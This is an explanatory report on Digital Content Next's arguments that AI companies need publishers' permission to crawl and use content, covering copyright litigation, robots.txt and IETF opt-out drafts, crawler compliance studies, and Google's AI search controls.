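# Digital Content Next on AI crawlers, scraping and technical opt-out controls

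## What Digital Content Next is and why it says AI crawlers need permission

Digital Content Next (DCN) is a US trade association for companies that publish news, entertainment and other media online. It began in 2001 as the Online Publishers Association and took its present name in 2014. Jason Kint is its chief executive, and Chris Pedigo runs its government affairs. In 2023, when DCN first took a position on generative AI, MediaPost's *News Trade Group Issues Principles To Govern Use Of Content* listed The New York Times, The Washington Post, The Wall Street Journal, Disney and NBCUniversal among DCN's members.

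These companies earn their money from advertising, subscriptions and licences. AI companies copy their work in bulk with crawlers, programs that automatically request web pages and save them. DCN holds that AI companies need the publisher's permission to do this, and its members have a lot of money at stake. The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over such copying. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) says a win for the defendants could weaken publishers' ability to control and charge for what AI companies scrape. DCN is an advocate in this dispute, so its account of the law needs checking against court decisions.

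### What happens to a page after a crawler fetches it

A crawler works through a list of web addresses. It sends each website's server a request much like a browser's, including a name that identifies it (its user agent), and the server returns the page's code. The crawler stores that copy and adds the page's links to its list. The exchange looks the same whatever the company running the crawler plans to do with the copy.

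A search engine uses it to build an index of which words appear on which pages, so that the engine can later show a link and a short snippet to someone who searches for those words. Publishers have mostly welcomed this because the links bring readers.

Training uses text to set or adjust an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the company gathered its material. It took a filtered version of an archive of billions of web pages, assembled by the non-profit Common Crawl, and added its own datasets. Scripts then extracted the readable text from the page code, sometimes omitting the byline or copyright notice.

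Grounding happens later, when a user asks a question. ChatGPT's Browse function turned a question such as "when does MoMA open today" into a search query and sent it to Microsoft's Bing, which returned links and snippets. ChatGPT then picked the pages that looked relevant, requested them, took excerpts and wrote an answer with links to its sources. Google's AI Overviews are also grounded in web pages. According to OpenAI, more than 96 percent of the copies that the publishers attribute to Browse were only Bing snippets, which OpenAI obtained without contacting the publishers' sites. A page that a publisher opened to a search crawler can therefore end up in an AI answer without another visit to the site, which is one reason DCN demands permission for uses as well as crawling.

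### Permission and opt-out

A permission rule bars a company from using a publisher's content unless the publisher has agreed, while an opt-out rule allows the use unless the publisher has objected. The two rules give the same result for a publisher that has signed a licence or clearly refused. They differ when a publisher has done neither, as might happen with a local paper that has no technical staff or a large one that learns of a new crawler a year late. Only the opt-out rule makes that year's copying lawful.

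DCN set out its position in June 2023 in *DCN's Principles for Development and Governance of Generative AI*. The second of its seven principles is that AI developers should not crawl, ingest or use publishers' content for "training, surfacing or synthesizing" without "express authorization". DCN did not define those three words, but surfacing and synthesizing most naturally cover grounding, which means showing a publisher's material in an answer and writing new text from it. The principle adds that most publishers' terms do not authorize these uses, and that existing agreements, including those for search, were not made with them in mind. News/Media Alliance's *Global Principles on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which DCN signed with thirty other publishers' organisations, state more directly that a developer with permission to crawl for search must ask again before putting the content into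 a language model.

Two other clauses are relevant to crawling. DCN wants any copyright exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) to stay narrow. It also wants transparency rules that would let publishers enforce their rights over works in training datasets, which is hard to do when they don't know their work has been copied.

Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that content licensing at internet scale is impossible. An archive of billions of pages has too many owners for any company to bargain with each of them. This is a serious objection to requiring permission across the whole web, but it has less force for DCN's own members, which are large, easy to find and used to selling licences. DCN's partial answer for everyone else is a machine-readable signal that a site could use to grant or refuse particular uses.

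The legal case for the rule has four premises: that copyright protects a page even without a paywall, that a site's terms of service bind crawlers, that most AI use goes beyond fair use, and that a publisher's silence is not consent. The case comes mostly from *Publishers need a new robots.txt for the AI era*, an article by DCN's government affairs head (Pedigo, 2024), but the fair use argument comes from the 2023 principles.

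### Copyright without a paywall

Pedigo writes that an article anyone can read for free is "not free for the taking". This is right as a statement of copyright law, and hardly anyone disputes it. Copyright arises when someone writes the article down, whatever the publisher charges for it.

The dispute is about how much copyright covers. "Nobody owns facts," OpenAI told the court in New York, and The New York Times cannot stop ChatGPT from telling a user where the Dow closed. The judge in that case, Sidney Stein, had already accepted part of this in 2025, when he held that two works are not legally similar if they share only facts and ideas. But a crawler copies the whole article, including its wording, and the facts are extracted afterwards. OpenAI argues that this copying is fair use, citing decisions in which courts allowed a company to copy protected work to reach the unprotected material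 inside it. Pedigo's premise therefore holds, but it establishes less than DCN needs, because it shows only that the copying requires a legal excuse, not whether AI companies have one.

### Terms of service

Publishers also rely on the terms of service posted on their sites, which Pedigo says should override any machine-readable signal. A contract would give publishers a useful second legal claim, because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not in itself to breach of contract.

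A site's terms bind a crawler's operator only if the operator agreed to them. Most sites put their terms behind a link at the foot of the page, and a crawler doesn't click to accept them. American courts generally look for notice of the terms and some conduct that shows agreement. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the federal appeals court for New York, the Second Circuit, refused to hold people to software terms that appeared below the download button. Two years later, in *Register.com v. Verio*, the same court held Verio to the terms of a database it queried automatically every day, because Verio knew the terms and kept coming back. A big AI company that has received a publisher's objections in writing is in a position much like Verio's, unlike the operator of an unknown crawler on its first visit.

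A second obstacle is that federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that amount to a complaint about copying. The Second Circuit applied this rule in an unpublished 2022 order to a lyrics website that accused Google of breaking its terms of service, although the website did not own the lyrics. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported that Stein applied it to the publisher Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI. His ruling was not about contract, but a publisher that sues over its terms should still expect the defendant to argue that the claim is really about copyright. This looks like the weakest of DCN's four premises.

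### Fair use

Most of DCN's argument depends on fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use (above all whether it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose), the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. In its 2023 principles, DCN concedes that this test applies to AI but predicts that most use of publishers' content, for training and for output, would go "far beyond the scope of fair use".

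The first two rulings on generative AI instead favored the AI companies. In June 2025 federal judges in California decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, two cases brought by book authors. OpenAI's brief quotes the *Bartz* ruling's description of training as "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes", and notes that both judges found it reasonable to copy entire books for the purpose. But both wins were limited. The *Bartz* judge did not excuse the pirated books that Anthropic had kept in a central library, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. Meta won on a record that its judge called thin, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The same judge set out a theory of "market dilution", under which large amounts of machine-written text can damage the market for human work without reproducing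 any of it, and suggested that news might be especially exposed. The theory helps DCN's members, but it did not decide the case, and other courts are free to ignore it.

Publishers got a better result on September 29, 2026, when the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected ROSS Intelligence's fair use defence. ROSS had trained a legal search engine on thousands of Westlaw "headnotes", Thomson Reuters' short summaries of points of law. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) called the decision the first of its kind by a US appeals court. The victory is narrower than that suggests, because ROSS's tool found court opinions but wrote nothing itself, and it competed directly with Westlaw. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary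 Copyright Case'*. The decision also does not bind judges in New York. A chatbot that answers a reader's question from that day's news article arguably resembles ROSS's tool more closely than training a general-purpose model does, so the ruling may help publishers more in disputes over grounding than in disputes over training.

The most important case for DCN is the one before Stein, which combines suits by The New York Times, Ziff Davis, other publishers and book authors. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers each asked him to decide central questions without a trial. OpenAI's expert had searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim passages. A second expert, the economist Avi Goldfarb, compared individual users' behaviour and found that starting to use ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the publishers' sites.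 Much of the publishers' evidence is under seal. PPC Land found in the public version that Microsoft had recorded lower click-through rates to the publishers' sites from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing search, though the rates themselves are blacked out. The publishers also calculated that generating a million news-style articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices.

Kint (2026) responded to the filings four days later in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it*, arguing that the case should depend on substitution, meaning whether the product made from the original replaces it. He wants the court to judge each act of copying separately (acquiring the articles, training on them, grounding answers in them, reproducing them), so that ChatGPT's usefulness cannot excuse them all. He also stresses that fair use is a defence, so the AI companies must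 prove that they did no harm.

Kint has good reason to separate the uses, since even OpenAI's brief defends training and browsing under separate headings. He is less convincing on harm. He has a fair point that growth in the Times's total traffic cannot show that copying a given article was harmless, but he does not address Goldfarb's user-level analysis, which is OpenAI's better evidence.

Part of the article responds to the US government, which had filed a statement supporting OpenAI on September 1. The statement cited the national interest in a strong AI industry (United States, 2026), and Kint calls the security argument lobbying in disguise. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) noted that the statement is only advisory.

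Stein had not ruled by mid-November, when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) counted 56 outside briefs, including DCN's in support of the publishers. On December 4 the Second Circuit revived a related suit in which the news site Raw Story accuses OpenAI of stripping copyright information from its articles. According to Raw Story's own account (2026), the court decided only that the publisher may amend its complaint and continue the case. DCN's 2023 prediction therefore remains unresolved for news, though early rulings on training with books have gone against it.

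### Silence

Pedigo writes that a publisher's failure to use a technical signal "is not permission (either explicit or implicit)" to scrape. AI companies answer with the doctrine of implied licence, under which a court can infer consent from conduct and sometimes from inaction. *Implied Licenses in the Age of AI* (Pomerantz, 2025) traces the doctrine's use online to *Field v. Google* (2006). Blake Field, a blogger, knew that a tag in his pages would stop Google from showing stored copies of them. He left the tag out and sued, and the court held that he had in effect granted a licence. A Pennsylvania court applied the same reasoning in 2008 to an author who had not used robots.txt, a text file that site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away.

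OpenAI now makes the same argument about Browse. It announced Browse's user agent in March 2023 and explained how to block it. Times employees discussed the announcement on April 1, but the paper waited nearly a year before blocking the user agent. OpenAI says that any copies Browse made in the meantime were licensed. It does not make this claim about training, and the claim would be hard to make for text it collected before telling anyone how to refuse.

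Other decisions favour DCN. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a judge in the same New York district refused to treat the absence of a robots.txt block as a licence for a news-monitoring company, saying that this would unfairly shift the burden onto copyright owners. OpenAI replies that the judge treated robots.txt as a single on-off switch, whereas OpenAI gives its crawlers separate names so that publishers can choose which uses to allow. According to PayAuthors' summary, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers told Stein that copyright is not an "opt out" regime and that they had in any case objected through their terms, blocking and lawsuits.

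Pomerantz draws two conditions from the case law. An industry practice must warn owners that inaction may count as permission, and the owner must have known how to refuse and chosen not to. She adds that courts may hesitate to apply the search-engine cases to AI, which can compete with the sites it copies from. By those two conditions, Pedigo is right about a publisher that had never heard of a crawler. His argument is weaker for a large publisher whose staff read the announcement and left the file unchanged, and it weakens further as more sites use such opt-outs.

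## What robots.txt can and cannot tell an AI crawler

How much a court should infer from a publisher's silence depends partly on what the publisher could have expressed. The main tool for telling crawlers what a publisher wants is robots.txt, a file of requests at the root of a website. Site owners have used it since the mid-1990s, at first mostly to keep crawlers from overloading their servers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, published a formal specification for it, RFC 9309, in 2022.

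### How a compliant crawler reads the file

The crawler first requests robots.txt and may reuse its copy for up to 24 hours. The file consists of groups of rules, and each group opens with one or more user agents. The crawler looks for the group that carries its own name. If there is none, it uses the group marked with an asterisk. It then compares the address of the page it wants with the paths in that group. The longest matching path decides, and if an Allow rule and a Disallow rule tie, the crawler may fetch the page. Here is a short file for a news site:

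```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
Disallow: /subscribers/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
```

GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI. The single slash matches every path, so GPTBot does not crawl any of the site. OAI-SearchBot, which indexes pages for ChatGPT's search feature, may fetch anything outside the subscribers' section. That includes the archive, because a crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group. A publisher could easily overlook this rule.

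The file can allow search and refuse training only because OpenAI runs a separate crawler for each. If one crawler did both jobs, the publisher would have to accept both or refuse both. Even with separate crawlers, the publisher relies on OpenAI's word that pages fetched for search stay out of training. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* that site owners can neither enforce nor verify this. Refusing GPTBot also doesn't block Common Crawl, whose archive OpenAI has used for training. To refuse Common Crawl, the publisher needs another group of rules for its crawler, CCBot. If another website reposts the article, that website's file applies to the copy.

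### Purpose, compliance and names

RFC 9309 lets a publisher specify which crawlers may fetch which pages, but it has no field for what a crawler's operator may do with those pages afterwards.

Compliance with robots.txt is also voluntary. A web server will normally send a page to a crawler that ignores the file, unless the publisher has set up a block. Publishers can argue in court that ignoring robots.txt shows bad faith, but the standard provides no penalty.

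Robots.txt rules depend on crawlers identifying themselves honestly. A user agent is a line of text in the request, and an operator can replace it with the one that an ordinary browser sends. Digiday reported that many scrapers are indistinguishable from human visitors. The asterisk group covers such a crawler in theory, but an operator that disguises its crawler is unlikely to obey it. Honest operators pose a smaller problem, because a publisher that wants to refuse only AI crawlers has to learn each new crawler's name before it can write a rule for it.

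In his 2024 article, DCN's Pedigo wrote that under current standards "publishers can only block or allow crawlers by domain", and cannot make exceptions by company, bot and purpose. This is wrong about RFC 9309, which lets a publisher address a rule to one company's bot and confine it to one folder, as the example does. He may have meant that each file covers only the site it sits on, which is true but a different complaint. He is right that publishers cannot make exceptions by purpose, and his proposal depends on that point.

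### Pedigo's proposal for a new protocol

Pedigo published his article in October 2024, a month after the Internet Architecture Board, the IETF's architecture committee, held a workshop on the subject. He asked the IETF to update robots.txt so that publishers could permit scraping for some purposes, such as search, and refuse it for others, such as language model training and other commercial generative AI.

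He attached several conditions, most of which concern law more than file formats. Two repeat his legal premises that terms of service override signals and that silence is not consent. Any ambiguity would count in the rights holder's favour. AI companies would have to disclose which bots they run and why, so that publishers did not depend on "the whims of AI developers" to learn the bots' names. The protocol would carry only permissions and refusals, and the market could build licensing systems on top. He also insisted that publishers should not have to accept AI scraping to appear in search, a demand aimed mainly at Google.

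If a publisher that does nothing has already refused under these conditions, a machine-readable "no" adds fairly little to its legal position, though it does give the AI company notice. The important signal becomes "yes", and a crawler would have to treat every site without one as closed. AI companies have little reason to adopt such a protocol voluntarily, and Pedigo does not explain who would make them.

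The condition about terms of service also creates a practical difficulty. A crawler can read a signal in a fraction of a second, but if the terms can override it, the operator also has to interpret the terms of every site, which machine-readable signals are supposed to make unnecessary.

### What the IETF has produced

The IETF chartered the AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group in January 2025 and gave it until August to deliver two specifications. According to the group's history page, IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, the deadline was then extended by a year. The chairs gave the reason in their IETF slides from October 2025. The group's last call, the final review before a draft moves on, had failed, and the disagreements were stronger than anyone had realised. By August 2026 the group had two working drafts and no finished standard.

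*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines two purposes for using content. "AI model training" means using content to modify the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. "Search" means using content in an application whose main purpose is to select items and direct users to them. Each search result must link to the original, and any excerpt must help the user judge whether the result is relevant. Generated summaries do not qualify. A publisher that allows search also allows the search engine to train models on its pages, if those models serve only that search application. An IETF blog post explains that the group chose purposes over technologies because search engines already use AI throughout their systems.

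The companion draft, Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, specifies how to attach these preferences to a page. A publisher can send them with the page itself or add a new kind of line to robots.txt:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

RFC 9309 gives publishers no way to let any crawler fetch a site while asking that nobody train on it. The preference in force when a crawler fetches a page is the one that applies, so a preference added to robots.txt today does not cover copies that AI companies already hold.

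Neither purpose covers grounding. At an April 2026 meeting, some participants called a grounding preference critical, saying that crawlers gathering material for AI answers were replacing search traffic and cutting referrals to small publishers (IETF, *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes*, 2026). In September the vocabulary went from two categories to three (日高, *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案*, 2026), with the third for use in AI answers (AI観測ラボ, *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？*, 2026). But the group had not agreed on the third category. On November 4, Cooper wrote that the definitions of training and search were mostly settled, while the argument over grounding continued (*What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, 2026).

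By then the largest companies had moved ahead of the group. On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a simpler signal, which Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had described in his own draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. The draft uses a control token, a name that belongs to no crawler and only expresses how companies may use the pages their crawlers fetch. The token is `__usage_ai-training`, according to News Wire's *Google, OpenAI and Microsoft back one AI training opt-out* (2026). A publisher writes it where a crawler's name would go, with `Disallow: /` underneath. This needs no new syntax, so many existing crawlers could read it almost at once. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper thinks it may become the standard in practice because all four companies have promised to support it by 2027.

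DCN's members benefit from using one line instead of a growing list of crawler names, but the token covers less than the publicity suggested. Cooper points out that it has no counterpart for search. Its meaning also varies by company. OpenAI describes its support as voluntary and limits it to "foundational generative AI training" in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that at Google the token will also cover grounding in Gemini.

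Microsoft's plan illustrates DCN's concern about opt-outs. Some publishers have used the older NoArchive and NoCache tags to keep their pages out of Microsoft's AI products. Rijo reports that those tags will stop working as an AI opt-out on March 1, 2027, and that the sites must switch to the new signal to stay protected. A publisher that opted out years ago but misses the announcement will then look as if it had never objected.

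### How much of the proposal survived

The working group's drafts provide part of the purpose signal that Pedigo wanted and leave licensing to others, as he asked. They do less to meet his legal conditions.

Participants at the April meeting considered a proposal very close to Pedigo's, under which terms of service would legally override signals. Some objected that terms a site writes by itself are different from a negotiated contract, and one said that the IETF has no mandate to rank legal instruments. The August draft says only that preferences are without prejudice to applicable laws, so Pedigo can still make his argument in court, but the draft doesn't support it.

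Keller and Thomson side with neither camp on silence. If a publisher has stated no preference, the result is "unknown", and they take no position on what a company should do next. When two statements conflict, the refusal takes precedence, much as Pedigo proposed. But a garbled statement also counts as "unknown", and a single capital letter in a label is enough to garble it.

*Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) lists crawler identification, audits, transparency and enforcement among the topics that participants agreed to leave aside, at least at first. This is a serious omission for publishers, because they can't tell whether anyone is honouring their preferences unless they can identify crawlers and check what they do. Participants themselves named the lack of monitoring as the biggest reason for distrust.

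DCN seems to have had little direct part in this. It is not on the workshop's attendee list, although people from NBCUniversal, News Corp, the Financial Times and the BBC are. Neither Kint nor Pedigo appears in the minutes of the April meeting. DCN may still have contributed through its members or the group's public mailing list.

### How many publishers use robots.txt against AI

Liu and colleagues examined old copies of robots.txt files from sites that stayed among the 100,000 most popular from October 2022 to October 2024, and found that more than 10 percent of the sites had explicitly refused AI crawlers. A few later removed their refusals, probably after signing licences. Smaller rights holders were much less prepared. Of the 203 professional artists the same researchers surveyed, 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt.

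News publishers now use robots.txt much more than they used to. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a 2026 survey by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, checked the robots.txt files of about 500 publishers to see which crawlers each refused across its whole site. It included publishers that refused IPTC's own crawler, since omitting them would have hidden the sites most likely to object.

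| User agent | What it is for | Publishers refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| CCBot | Common Crawl's public archive | 41.3% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI's training data | 38.1% |
| ChatGPT-User | Pages that ChatGPT fetches for a user | 24.8% |
| OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT's search index | 20.0% |
| archive.org_bot | The Internet Archive | 10.6% |
| bingbot | Microsoft's search index | 1.2% |

Publishers use crawler names to distinguish purposes. Almost twice as many refuse OpenAI's training crawler as its search crawler, and hardly any refuse Bing. But 50.9 percent refuse none of the AI crawlers that IPTC tracks. The choice between an opt-out rule and a permission rule matters most for these publishers, and the survey doesn't show which is closer to what they want. Some may have licences, some may block crawlers by other means, and others may never have thought about it.

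### Whether AI crawlers comply

Liu and colleagues also set up their own websites and watched which AI crawlers obeyed their robots.txt files. Of the 24 user agents they studied, eight gave a clear result. Seven complied, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot, and ByteDance's Bytespider did not. This is decent evidence that the big American companies' declared crawlers followed the rules at the time, though the test could not detect a company that also scraped under a false name. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) also found selective compliance in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*.

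More recent figures come from TollBit, which monitors bots for publishers and sells a paywall that charges those bots. Its report for the first half of 2026 covered page fetchers, which load pages that AI systems need for users' requests. PPC Land (2026) reported that about 15 percent of identified fetchers on European sites reached addresses that robots.txt disallowed for them. Fernandez (2026) reported in *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs robots.txt* that some fetchers broke the rule on about half of the sites that named them, while others did so on fewer than 15 percent.

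TollBit has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt fails, so these numbers need independent confirmation. They could also be too low, since they cover only fetchers TollBit could identify. They can't be compared with the 13.3 percent in TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) to show a trend, because that figure is a different measure, a share of all AI bot visits in the second quarter of 2025.

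The results are compatible with Liu and colleagues' results, because most of the crawlers that passed their test collect training data. Companies can argue that a fetcher acts for a person, much as a browser does, and so need not follow rules written for crawlers. Liu and colleagues noted that Meta did not promise in its documentation that its fetcher would obey robots.txt. Robots.txt therefore looks fairly dependable for stopping the large declared crawlers from collecting training data, but much less dependable for preventing grounding, where AI answers compete most directly with DCN's members.

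### Archives and researchers

Refusals aimed at AI companies can also shut out other people. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble (2026) argues in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that people use automated access to find, preserve and analyse information online. The IPTC figures give her argument some support. About one publisher in ten refuses the Internet Archive, and publishers most often refuse the crawler run by Common Crawl, whose archive serves researchers as well as AI companies. Liu and colleagues used that archive to reconstruct the history of robots.txt.

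The IETF group has struggled with whether to list exceptions to publishers' preferences. Its December 2025 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025), named research and preservation among the priorities that could justify ignoring a publisher's preference. At the April meeting, one participant defended such a list because cautious libraries and universities would rely on it, and another replied that writing exceptions was outside the group's remit. By August, the list was no longer in the draft.

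Pedigo's article only partly answers this. He calls non-commercial research a "relatively benign" reason for scraping, and signals that distinguish between purposes would let a publisher refuse training while leaving its pages open to archives. But he proposes no exception for researchers, and he complains that some previously benign crawlers now gather material for commercial AI. That complaint is hard to dismiss because Common Crawl can copy a page without training anything, and an AI company can then train on the copy. A purpose signal would protect both the archive and the publisher only if the publisher's preference stayed attached to the archived page and the AI company looked for it there.

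## Google-Extended and the demand to separate search from AI

Publishers can block OpenAI's training crawler and still admit its search crawler, but they can't do the same with Google because Googlebot collects pages for both search and AI. Blocking Googlebot entirely is hardly an option. Pedigo wrote in 2024 that no publisher had dared to exclude Google, which has more than 90 percent of the search market. Google's answer to this problem was to let publishers object to some uses of a page while Googlebot continued to fetch it.

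### What Google-Extended controls

Google introduced Google-Extended in September 2023. It is a control token, and a publisher that wants to use it for a whole site adds two lines to robots.txt:

```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

Google-Extended has no crawler of its own. According to Google's crawler documentation, the company's existing crawlers fetch the pages, so a publisher's server logs look the same before and after it adds the two lines. By adding them, the publisher asks Google not to use its pages to train the Gemini models behind the Gemini chatbot and Vertex AI, a service for companies that build on Google's models. The lines also rule out some grounding in those products.

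The token does not affect a site's place in Google Search. It also does not keep a site's content out of AI Overviews or AI Mode, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining Google-Extended*. AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google began placing above search results in May 2024, and AI Mode is a conversational version of search. Google treats both as part of Search, and they can use any page that Googlebot may index.

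Publishers' control over training is less clear-cut. Google tells them to use Google-Extended to limit training of the models that write AI Overviews. But according to PPC Land (2026), Google still needed to extend the token to cover fine-tuning, further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. Google told the UK competition authority that it could keep pages whose publishers opted out from being used in future fine-tuning of its search-only models, but could not remove what those models had already learned.

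The shared AI training opt-out that Google and three other companies announced in October 2026 won't separate search from AI. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, reports that Google will treat the signal as a Google-Extended block, which doesn't affect AI Overviews.

### One article in Google's systems

Suppose a magazine publishes a guide to getting red wine out of a carpet. Googlebot fetches the guide and Google adds it to the search index. When someone searches for help with a stain, Google shows a link to the guide, with a short preview, among the ranked results. Google may also have a Gemini model write an answer from pages in the index and put it above the links. The reader can then treat the carpet without visiting the magazine's site. Blocking Google-Extended changes none of this, because a model can summarise a guide it has never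 trained on.

Before 2026 the magazine could keep the guide out of AI Overviews by removing it from Google Search altogether or by adding a nosnippet tag, which Search Engine Journal described as the main way to opt out. The tag keeps the text out of AI answers, but it also removes the preview from the ordinary search result, which gives people less reason to click. Google has other tags that shorten the preview or withhold part of a page, so a publisher could reduce this loss but not avoid it entirely.

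| Control | Ordinary search result | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Google-Extended | No change | No change |
| noindex tag | Removed | Removed |
| nosnippet tag | Link stays, preview goes | Text kept out |
| Search Console switch (2026) | No change, according to Google | Text and links removed |

Pedigo wrote in 2024 that a publisher had to "opt out of search entirely" to avoid Google's AI answers. This overlooks nosnippet, which let a publisher avoid them while staying in search. But his underlying complaint was sound, because every way of refusing hurt the publisher in ordinary search.

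### DCN's demands and its traffic survey

Pedigo wrote that search and AI scraping "must not be comingled". Kint (2025), in *Facts*, turned this into four demands on Google and its regulators. Google should disclose click-through rates for AI Overviews, broken down by query type, content type and geography, in a form that outsiders can audit. Publishers should get a "real opt-out" that lets them block use of their content in AI answers without losing search visibility. Google should pay for licences, as OpenAI and Amazon have done. Regulators should treat AI Overviews and AI Mode as part of Google's search monopoly.

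Kint based the demands on a survey of DCN's members. Nineteen companies, twelve in news and seven in other media, reported their traffic from Google Search over eight weeks in May and June 2025. Median traffic fell 10 percent from the year before overall, 7 percent for the news companies and 14 percent for the others. Declines outnumbered gains two to one, and most declines were between 1 and 25 percent. The figure in the headline of Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic* is the top of that range, not the median.

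Kint told Digiday that AI Overviews had directly caused the losses, as many of the companies believed. The survey can't establish that because it has no control group, such as similar searches without an AI Overview. It therefore can't separate the effect of AI Overviews from changes in Google's ranking, people taking questions to ChatGPT or a busier news period in 2024. The sample is also small. About half of DCN's members are missing, and with only seven non-news companies, the median for that group in any week is the fourth-highest figure. The survey may also understate the effect of AI Overviews, because Google had already begun rolling them out in the United States by May 2024, so the baseline may include some of that effect.

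The smaller decline for news than for other content fits Kint's explanation, because members reported seeing fewer AI Overviews on breaking news, but this evidence is suggestive at best.

Google's head of search, Liz Reid, had already disputed such studies in a blog post that August, writing that outside estimates "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic". Google said that AI was bringing sites "higher-quality clicks". Kint objected that the post contained no supporting data. Reid's claim was also about traffic to the whole web, which could hold steady while readers moved from magazines to Reddit and YouTube. In February 2026, in its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026), Google still denied that its recent changes to Search had harmed publishers.

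Data on individual searches provide better evidence. A British publishers' association told regulators about a lifestyle site that stayed on the first page of results for a query about getting rid of an insect. Google showed its link about as often as before, but the share of people who clicked fell from 5.1 to 0.6 percent in a year. Lower ranking or weaker demand can't easily explain that, although the association presumably picked a striking case. PPC Land reports that the search analytics company Ahrefs examined 300,000 keywords in February 2026 and found that AI Overviews were associated with a 58 percent lower click-through rate. This is a correlation, and the questions that trigger AI Overviews may be ones that people can answer at a glance anyway. These findings make it likely that AI Overviews reduce clicks to publishers, but they don't show how much of DCN's 10 percent is due to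 AI Overviews.

Google could settle much of the argument with its own click records. In 2026 it gave site owners new reports on their appearances in AI features, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) found that the reports show only how often a page appears, not how many clicks it gets.

### The American court and the British regulator

When Kint published the survey, Judge Amit Mehta was about to rule on remedies in the US government's search monopoly case against Google. Kint wanted him to adopt the Justice Department's proposed safeguards for publishers, and told Digiday that these would separate Google's AI crawler from its search crawler. *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* (Cohen and Davies, 2026) describes the proposal as an opt-out, which would not require a second crawler.

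Mehta rejected the safeguards on September 2, 2025. According to Cohen and Davies, he found that the government had not given a "sufficient factual basis" for them and that they did not fit the case closely enough. He did not decide that publishers were unharmed. Ten days after the ruling, Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google over the same practices. In March 2026 a federal court dismissed a separate publishers' case for lack of standing, without deciding whether Google's use of content for AI breaks antitrust law.

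Publishers did better in Britain, where the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose rules on a company with entrenched market power without first showing that it broke competition law. On June 3, 2026, the CMA used this power to require Google to let publishers withhold their content from both training and grounding, inside and outside search. The rule covers AI answers shown to people in the UK. Google may not punish a publisher for withholding content, for example by ranking it lower, and must provide click data and clear attribution.

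The rule does not cover every copy that Google gets from other sources. PPC Land reports that Google may not knowingly pay someone else to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may use open-source datasets whose makers obtained the content legally. The CMA did not order Google to pay publishers, but it expects that the right to refuse will give them more bargaining power. It has said it may take further measures to secure "a fair exchange of value".

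Google announced its switch the same day and tested it first with some British sites. The switch is a setting in Search Console, Google's free tool for website owners. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, a site is included unless its owner changes the setting. Excluding a site removes its links from AI Overviews and AI Mode and stops Google from grounding answers in its pages, usually within a few days. Google promises that the choice won't affect ordinary ranking. The switch does not cover training, so publishers still need Google-Extended to opt out of that.

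Since August 31, 2026, Google has offered the switch to websites worldwide, so DCN's American members can use it. For searches in the United States, however, they have only Google's promise not to penalise them for using it, and no regulator there could stop Google from withdrawing the switch. It is also unclear whether sites that opt out will stay in Google's Top Stories carousel of news articles, which now appears inside some AI Overviews. John Shehata of the analytics company NewzDash expects them to disappear from it, but Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* notes that Google has not confirmed this.

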